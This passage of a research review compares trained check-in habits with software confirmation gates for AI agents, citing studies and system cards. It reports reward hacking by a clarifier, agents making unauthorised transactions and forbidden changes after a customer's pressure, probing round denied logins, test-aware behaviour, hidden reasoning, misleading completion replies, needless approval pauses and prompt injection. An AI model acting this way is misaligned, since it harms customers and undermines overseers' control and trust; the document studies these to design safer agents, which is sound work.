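The last row shows that a model learns little about asking from a reward for correct answers alone, even where a question would have led to a better answer. Prompting did no better. When told that it could ask or answer, the untrained model asked a question in response to 32.9% of the unclear requests and 41.0% of the clear ones.

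In a realistic mix of requests, most of the trained model's questions would be needless. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are unclear, so out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask a question on roughly 140 of the 160 unclear ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About 61% of its questions would therefore be needless. When the same method was applied to another model, Gemma-2-9B, it asked on 81.3% of unclear requests and 3.1% of clear ones, which would make only about 17% of its questions needless. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to the model and how much to luck.

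*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a version of the same Qwen model to book hotels, restaurants and trains. A language model graded each question, for example on whether it addressed the missing information. The share of completed tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 to 5.8 turns. A simpler method, which trained the model to prefer conversations with a question over those without one, reached 45.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the training conversations, which contain deliberate ambiguities, rather than from reinforcement learning.

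SpeakRL doesn't penalise needless questions, as Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge. Part of its reward checks the format of the output and gives full marks only if the output contains a question, so the reward favours asking every time. The researchers also trained and tested the model on the same part of a dialogue collection, and they don't report how often it asked needlessly.

### When vague questions pay

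In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward on the retail tasks from τ-bench. They added a small model, the clarifier, which reads the conversation after each tool call and decides whether to ask the customer a question. Its reward is how much the question and reply raise the average log probability per word of the customer's written goal.

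In early experiments, the clarifier learned to keep asking whether the customer wanted to add anything. The simulated customer was a cooperative language model that responded to such questions by revealing the next part of its goal, so each question earned a high reward. This is reward hacking, where a model collects reward without learning what the reward was meant to teach. The habit did not help in harder tasks that required specific questions.

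For training, Deng and colleagues changed the simulated customer so that it answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and gave details only when asked specific, relevant questions. They went back to the cooperative customer for the final tests. Averaged over five agents, the trained clarifier raised task success from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained clarifier asked 2.6 and slightly lowered success. Deng and colleagues give no figures for the clarifier trained with the cooperative customer, so how much the stricter customer helped is unknown.

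CIGAsk's simulated user also pushes back on vague questions and gives only the detail the model asked for. The quality of the simulated user still matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in this role with a 3-billion-parameter model, its replies matched the user's real intention in only one of the eight cases they checked, and the trained model asked about only 46.2% of unclear requests. These models have learned to question a simulated user that knows exactly what it wants. None of the three studies tested whether the skill carries over to people, who may be vague or mistaken themselves.

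### Why the same rewards miss permission

In one example from Deng and colleagues, their reward penalizes a request for permission. A customer wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a gift card. Asking for the payment method earns 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange, which Deng and colleagues describe as redundant, earns −0.05 because the customer only repeats what the conversation already contains.

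But τ-bench's rules require such a confirmation before an exchange. The question in the example wouldn't fully satisfy those rules because it leaves out the payment method, but a complete question would have the same problem with the reward. In another of the paper's cases, an airline agent upgraded a customer's cabin before getting a confirmation, and the clarifier asked about the budget only afterwards. The outcome looked correct but broke the airline's rules.

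The problem lies in what the reward measures. If users agree to 97% of requests, as they do in Claude Code, the average information in their answer is

−0.97 ln 0.97 − 0.03 ln 0.03 ≈ 0.13.

Asking which of four equally likely payment methods to use has an information gain of ln 4, or about 1.39, ten times as much. When simulated customers always agree, asking for permission gains no information. Such requests are useful because they prevent the occasional expensive mistake and leave the decision to the customer, but information gain measures neither benefit.

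CIGAsk's reward for when to ask would be easier to adapt. A developer could replace the label "unclear" with "needs approval", which follows directly from the shop's rules. None of the three studies tried this.

### What a late question costs

Clarification also loses value as the agent works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work, whether or not the agent had asked. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with real software tools, these were the shares of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

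| Information supplied | What the user wants | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that misunderstands the goal will soon do work that it can't salvage even after getting the right answer. It can often find the right data by itself, so questions about data can wait a little longer. The table is based on 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for data, so small differences mean little.

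In Gulati and colleagues' results on coding tasks, learning the goal after 90% of the work still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. This contradicts their conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Late answers more consistently lead to wasted work. On a benchmark of office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0% when the answer came after 10% of the work to 21.7% when it came after 90%.

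The agents rarely asked early enough on their own. In 100 sessions each on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three are older models.

Requests for permission, by contrast, are better made late. An early approval can be out of date by the time the agent uses it, and the customer can't yet see exactly what they are approving. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, suggests telling the model to finish all the work it is already allowed to do, so that the user approves a concrete result at the end. A well-trained agent would therefore ask what the customer wants in its first few steps and ask for permission just before the refund. A gate on refunds can supply only the request for permission.

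### How often deployed agents ask

OpenAI trains its models to ask for permission as well as clarification. In 2025, it wanted the model behind Operator, its agent for using websites, to confirm with the user before finalising purchases or sending emails, as OpenAI explained in the model's system card, a safety report published with a release. Newer models receive a confirmation policy, a written list of the situations in which they must stop and ask, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these scores for confirmation during computer use:

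| Action | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transaction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes message | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Other confirmations | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

These scores are high, and much higher than the rates at which small models learn to clarify. But they depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, designed to provoke mistakes. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome, with and without the confirmation policy in its instructions:

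| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

With a confirmation policy in both tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for confirming transactions in one and carried out unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases in the other. The tests measure different things, since an agent that asks first can still buy the wrong thing. Still, a developer can't assume that an agent will check in as often in confusing situations as it does in an ordinary test.

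The available figures for coding agents mostly concern clarification. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which MarketNews says covered 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, found that Claude stopped to ask more often as tasks became harder. The software company Cosmic reports from the study that, on the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. According to Darwin AI, the most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, at 35% of stops. The figures show that deployed agents do stop unprompted, but not how many stops were needed or how often Claude should have stopped and didn't.

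### Guarantees and unforeseen cases

A gate that covers every refund blocks any refund without an approval on record, while a trained habit only makes an unapproved refund unlikely. If an agent confirms 98% of transactions and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one unconfirmed transaction in 20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. LeanGuard stopped 338 unconfirmed database changes in its tests, which suggests how many a gate may need to catch, although the models tested were smaller and lacked OpenAI's training.

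A trained habit of checking in works better than a gate for actions that nobody listed, such as issuing store credit, because a gate either allows all unlisted actions or blocks them all.

The best evidence that training carries over to unforeseen cases comes from OpenAI, though it concerns whether models avoid unauthorised actions more than whether they check in. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier, unauthorised target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but had not trained Astra on planted targets like these. In a milder test, where the models ran into warnings such as a denied login, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

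The habit of asking for clarification also carries over to new kinds of questions to some extent. Li and colleagues tried their model on general-knowledge questions, which it had never seen in training. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one collection and 9.4% in another. The examples they give are sensible, such as asking which year a user meant by "best director this month".

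### The question and the needless pause

Training can improve the questions an agent asks. In CIGAsk, adding the reward for how to ask raised the answer score after a question from 0.700 to 0.768. A gate can reliably display the exact amount and card, but it can't detect that a customer seems to have misunderstood the return policy. No study has compared permission requests written by a trained agent with those generated by a gate, so we don't know which would lead customers to better decisions.

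Both approaches produce needless pauses. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking made unnecessary requests for confirmation, which it treats as a form of deceptive behaviour, and it reports testing for them in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card. The GPT-6 guide warns that Astra may stop to ask when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption, and it has an entry on "unnecessary approval pauses".

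The coding tool company Cursor reports that some of its business customers previously had about 40% of their agents' actions blocked. With a classifier deciding what to block, about 7% of chats led to at least one interruption. The first figure is a share of actions and the second is a share of chats, so they don't show how much the classifier helped. On a smaller scale, the refund gate also interrupts unnecessarily, because it asks even customers who have just confirmed every detail in the conversation. Nobody has published a direct comparison, which would have to give the same tasks to agents with enforced stops and agents trained to check in, then count the pauses that users considered unnecessary.

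### Injected instructions, further training and audits

Injected text that falsely reports an approval can mislead a trained agent, but not a gate that takes approvals only from its own confirmation screen. Models are getting better at resisting injected text. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks, and the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks aimed at harmful actions in general, so the results don't measure how often injected text makes a model skip a confirmation it would otherwise request.

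Further training can weaken the habit of checking in. The agent that Bao and colleagues trained only on finished tasks became far more likely to go ahead after an inaudible reply. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 for more autonomy and stopped relying on cautious instructions to keep models from overwriting users' data. The score for avoiding overwrites fell from 0.88 to 0.83, though the change in instructions may explain part of the drop. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, while its confirmation scores barely changed. A developer that keeps testing and training a specific habit can evidently preserve it across several releases. A gate doesn't need this upkeep because it isn't part of the model, but further training can teach the model to prefer routes that the gate doesn't cover.

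The habit is also easy to change without training. OpenAI's guide includes ready-made instructions that developers can use to make Astra ask less, for example by telling it to treat "can you…" as an order. The instructions make an exception for destructive or irreversible steps, but an online shop that copied them carelessly could weaken its refund confirmations without noticing.

An auditor can check a gate by reading its rules, confirming that every payment passes through it and inspecting its log, but has to test a trained habit many times. If an agent asks for permission in every one of n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the agent skips fewer than one confirmation in 1,000. The result applies only to situations like those in the tests, and only to the model version and instructions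 tested.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI lists this as a limit on its results and says that observing no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere. Reading the model's reasoning helps less than it used to, because Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information.

### The best case for each side

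The case for enforcement is strongest for actions like refunds, where the shop can name the action in advance, software can recognise it, and a mistake is hard to undo. A well-trained agent should check before issuing a refund anyway, so the gate adds at most one repeated question per refund. But defenders of training can point to the timing results. A gate stops the agent at the end, when a misunderstanding has already shaped the work. A customer who wanted an exchange then has to reject the prepared refund and start again, and one who approves prompts without reading them may not notice the mistake. This is a good reason to train the agent to ask early, but the final check is still just as useful.

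The case for training is strongest when nobody can list in advance which choices will need a check-in. A coding agent makes hundreds of choices, and which of them matter to the user depends on the project. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra caused fewer unintended outcomes without a confirmation policy (3.4%) than Sol did with one (8.0%). An outside check also helps less when the model is already careful. According to OpenAI figures reported by the developer site Tenten, having a second model review actions cut unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra.

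A small failure rate still matters for an action that happens often. Even with the confirmation policy, Astra carried out unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the workplace tests. Those tests were designed to cause mistakes, so the rate in an ordinary shop is probably much lower. But a shop that issues 1,000 refunds a day with a 0.1% failure rate would send out about one unapproved refund every day, which a gate could stop.

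## Can a learned judgement trigger an enforced pause?

A developer can also have the model judge whether a situation calls for the user and have a fixed rule determine what happens next. Claude Code's fallback prompt works roughly this way. A learned classifier blocks actions, and a fixed number of blocks triggers a prompt to the user. Such a design could cover choices that nobody listed in advance, and the model couldn't override the pause once it was triggered, but triggering it would still depend on the judgement being right.

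### A threshold on the model's own doubt

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model write down two numbers at every step: its confidence that the next action will help, and its request uncertainty (u), an estimate of how much the user has left open. A u of 0 means that the request has one correct reading, 0.5 that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 that critical details are missing. If u is 0.5 or more, the model must ask for clarification as its next action. A single confidence score would not distinguish a vague request from a clear one that is hard to carry out, and only a vague request is a reason to ask.

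In Matsnev's pseudocode, a test outside the model replaces the chosen action with a question when u is above the threshold. The printed prompts, however, only tell the model that its action "MUST" be a question, which leaves the model to compare u with the threshold and comply. As described, the pause is therefore prompted rather than enforced. To enforce it, the scaffold would have to read u and block any action other than a question when u is above the threshold.

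Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks in simulation, after removing details from half of the tasks. The F1 score below combines the share of questions that were warranted with the share of vague tasks that led to a question. These are averages over the five models:

| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
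| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The improvement is large, but an agent that always asked would score 0.67, because half of the tasks are vague. The agents that estimated request uncertainty separately correctly decided whether to ask in 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shopping tasks, which is about chance level.

The results also depend on the threshold. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the vague household tasks with a threshold of 0.5 and about 4% with 0.75. The extra instructions also slightly reduced task completion, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the new one across all benchmarks and models. Matsnev found that some agents reasoned about whether the request was clear instead of about the task.

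### Deriving the threshold from costs

Matsnev chose 0.5 as a balanced default. A better threshold follows from what mistakes and questions cost. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a question. Acting costs pL on average. If the answer removes the error, asking costs c. Asking therefore pays when

pL > c, or p > c/L.

Suppose a question costs 1, a wrong refund costs 50 and a wrong edit that the user can undo costs 2. The threshold is 1/50 = 2% for the refund and 1/2 = 50% for the edit:

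| Chance of error | Average cost of refunding | Average cost of editing | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 5% | 2.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 60% | 30.00 | 1.20 | 1 |

At a 5% chance of error, the agent should ask about the refund but make the edit without asking, so no single threshold suits both. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits this principle to a 1970 paper by Chow.

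*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version. The agent estimates how much each possible answer would improve its final choice, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

This measure also captures the value of asking permission, which rewards for information gain do not. If an unwanted refund costs 50, asking costs 1, and 3% of customers would refuse a refund, asking prevents an average loss of 1.50, so the agent asks. If only 1% would refuse, asking prevents an average loss of 0.50, so the agent skips the question and one customer in a hundred gets a refund they would have turned down. A shop that requires consent regardless of the odds has to enforce the question with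 a gate instead of leaving it to this calculation.

Assuming that the answer removes the error is also optimistic. *CAPTURE* (2026) adds the chance of a wrong answer to the cost of asking, so if the customer's answer is wrong 1% of the time, the refund threshold rises from 2% to 3%. If users approve without reading and catch only a share d of the errors put to them, asking is worthwhile when p > c/(dL). The rule therefore has the agent ask less often when people read less carefully. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands, and at that rate the refund threshold would be about 15%.

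### What an overconfident model does to the rule

Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of error is a tenth of the true chance. With a threshold of 2%, the agent starts asking about refunds only when the true chance reaches 20%. Just below that point, making a refund without asking has an expected loss of almost 10, compared with a loss of 1 for asking. For the edit, the estimate never exceeds 10%, so the agent never asks. This is less serious, because even an edit that is certain to be wrong adds only 1 to the loss from asking. Overconfidence does the most damage in high-stakes actions, because their thresholds are low.

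A developer who knew the size of the bias could correct for it by lowering the refund threshold to 0.2%, but the bias can change between settings. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, asked small language models ten times each whether an instruction to a robot was clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning answered "clear" all ten times for 199 household instructions and was wrong about 38 of them (19%), though some of the labels are debatable. For instructions to a factory robot and a delivery robot, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" answers were right. With the refund's costs, an agent that got a unanimous "clear" would need to ask a question in the household setting but not in the factory and delivery settings.

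Directly asking a model how confident it is has the same weakness. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on every benchmark, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Applying the threshold in software

Derner's system, CATWAY, leaves the judgement to the model and the decision to software. It combines the ten answers with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A simple statistical model, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, converts these into a probability for each of the four conditions. The software then chooses to act, ask or refuse, whichever has the lowest expected cost:

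expected cost of a = Σ cost(a, k) · P(k), summed over the conditions k.

The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot acts only when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. An operator can change the penalties without retraining.

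Derner compared this with prompts that left the choice to the model. The table gives the average cost per instruction over three small models, each with and without reasoning:

| Method | Household | Two new robots | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for a decision | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Prompt that also states the costs | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model. It was more cautious than the simplest prompt with harmless instructions, acting at once on 72% of the clear household ones, compared with 92%. The comparison favours CATWAY somewhat, because it had labelled examples and used eleven model calls per decision instead of one. Outside the household setting, its advantage over the prompt with costs was statistically significant in only two of six comparisons on each test set. No robot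 moved in these tests, and the user's replies were scripted.

Other evidence favours keeping the threshold out of the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models declined few additional questions as the stated penalty for errors rose, although they would have scored significantly higher by applying the best rule to their own stated confidence. Training may not fix this, since *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites an experiment in which models' decisions were insensitive to a threshold in the prompt after reinforcement learning.

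Models are better at judging when to hand over a decision if they reason first. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) set penalties under which a model should hand over whenever its confidence is below 75%. Stating these penalties barely helped Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning, but with reasoning it made the lowest-penalty choice 78.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 87.1% of the time. Software may therefore add less as models improve, except where even rare mistakes are serious.

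### Writing the allowed actions into the prompt

An enforced pause can also become part of what the model learns from. An ordinary action mask sets the refund's probability to zero, so training never updates its score. Verbalized action masking, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *VAM*, instead lists the allowed actions in the prompt and lets the model choose freely. Software then checks the choice. The reward for action a in state s is

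R(s, a) if a is on the list, and −Penalty if it is not,

and a breach ends the attempt. With a finite penalty, this is a soft mask, since the model can still pick a forbidden action. With an infinite one, the best policy never does, as under a hard mask.

Until the customer says yes, the refund agent's list of allowed actions would contain only "read" and "ask". If the model proposes a refund anyway, it loses points, and training makes that proposal less likely. A small penalty can be enough, as with other penalties for blocked proposals.

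However, the model learns to follow a list. It doesn't have to work out from the conversation that the customer hasn't agreed, because the list already reflects that. If the list is removed, the agent may do as badly as one trained behind an ordinary mask that is then removed. A developer could leave the list out of a growing share of training conversations while keeping the penalty, much as others gradually remove a shield, but nobody seems to have tried this.

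Zhang and colleagues aimed instead to make the model try more actions. Their training method compares several attempts at the same chess position, and the model learns nothing if every attempt contains the same move. They therefore remove the moves already tried from the list of available moves and sample again, until the best move appears or a fixed number of rounds has passed. A refund agent that proposes a refund in every attempt has the same problem, and removing "refund" from its list would make it try asking.

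A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on 10,000 held-out chess puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter one trained without the shrinking list. But chess software can list and score every legal move, and the models still had a list of moves during the tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method teaches check-ins, or how much of the benefit would remain without the list.

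### Checklist, directive or enforcement

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared ways of holding an agent to the state of its task. The agent manages a purchasing project over 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished steps again, which the agent must not repeat unless told to. The agent works under one of four conditions:

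- With the transcript, it has only the project plan and the conversation.
- With the checklist, it also gets an accurate list of finished, blocked and cancelled steps at every turn.
- With the directive, it gets one line about the requested step, such as "already done" or "execute now".
- With enforcement, it gets the directive, and software refuses any step that the task's state rules out.

A project counts as a success only if the agent makes no mistake in it. These are the results for projects with ten steps, with 128 projects behind each figure:

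| Condition | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directive | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Accurate information alone helped the smaller model little, and it often repeated steps that the checklist marked as done. Reasoning closed most of the gap for the larger model. The last row reflects the gate more than the agent, because a program that attempts every requested step without checking whether it should scores 99% behind the same gate.

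The gate still depended on the agent responding to its messages. When the researchers moved the directive from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, success with enforcement fell from 98% to 66% for Qwen3-235B. For Qwen3.6-35B, on projects with 15 steps, it fell from 97% to 26%. The gate still refused wrong steps, but the agents didn't complete the right ones. The agent's replies after a refusal could also mislead the user. In 70 of 86 cases, the smaller model's reply read as if the refused work was complete, until the researchers added an immediate notice of the refusal.

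They then tried similar methods on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, using 16 rules that the agent's own model had extracted from the airline's policy. With Qwen3-235B and 100 runs per condition, the results were:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Forbidden changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant state and rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
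| Enforcement | 54% | 0 |

The last three completion rates are too close to rank, but only enforcement stopped every forbidden change. In one run with warnings, a simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation, and the agent repeated the forbidden call as a "goodwill gesture".

Enforcement made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which completed 73.0% of tasks without the gate and 75.5% with it. To find out why, the researchers checked the conversations recorded without the gate against the rules. Qwen3.6-35B had broken a rule in 3.5% of its runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B, so there were few violations for the gate to catch.

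### When the gate itself relies on judgement

In the purchasing projects, a language model matched each of the user's messages to a step, and the gate relied on the result. With the original wording, these matches were almost always right. After another model reworded the requests, accuracy fell to just under 98%, or about one misread request per 44-turn project. The success rate fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives. It hardly changed in the transcript and checklist conditions, which didn't use the matches.

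The result was worse on PM-Bench, a simulated week in which the agent must notice when each planned task is due. A model judged from the text which tasks were due, and a gate blocked the agent from choosing any others. With Qwen3.6-35B as both judge and agent, the judge recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct. The agent's F1 score was 0.55, compared with 0.63 without help and 0.72 with a list of its open tasks. With a gate that blocked only finished or cancelled tasks, it scored 0.66.

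The damage came partly from the gate refusing the action on a doubtful judgement when the agent had nobody to ask. If the same judgement triggers a question, a false alarm takes some of the user's time but doesn't make the task fail. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a gate ask the user when it can't determine which step a request refers to, though they didn't test this.

### Dividing the work

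These results suggest fixed gates for a short list of irreversible effects, such as payments, deletions of data without a backup and messages to outsiders. The gates should check stored facts, and the model's judgement should not be able to open them. For everything else, the model can estimate the chance of a mistake, and software can force a question if the estimate exceeds c/L. The learned judgement can then only add pauses, so if it misses something, the user is no worse off than with the fixed gates alone.

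The third part is a regular sandbox trial with the gates off, to measure how often the agent asks without being forced to. The trial also provides data for setting the threshold. If refunds that the model rates as 1% likely to be wrong are actually wrong 10% of the time, the developer can correct the estimate, at least for similar conversations.

Researchers have tested parts of this design:

| Part | Tested | Not tested |
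|---|---|---|
| Fixed gates | Language-model agents with simulated customers | The effect on real customers' decisions |
| Learned judgement with a threshold in software | Written instructions to robots, with scripted replies | Agents at work with real users |
| Trials without gates | Airline conversations checked against the rules afterwards | Language models that had trained behind a confirmation gate |

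No published experiment combines all three in one agent. The main risk of combining them is that enforced and learned pauses draw on the same user's attention. If a session has two payments that require confirmation and the model also chooses to ask 20 questions about edits, only two of the 22 prompts concern payments, and the user may approve those two as quickly as the rest. The cost of a question, c, should therefore include the attention it takes from the most important prompts.
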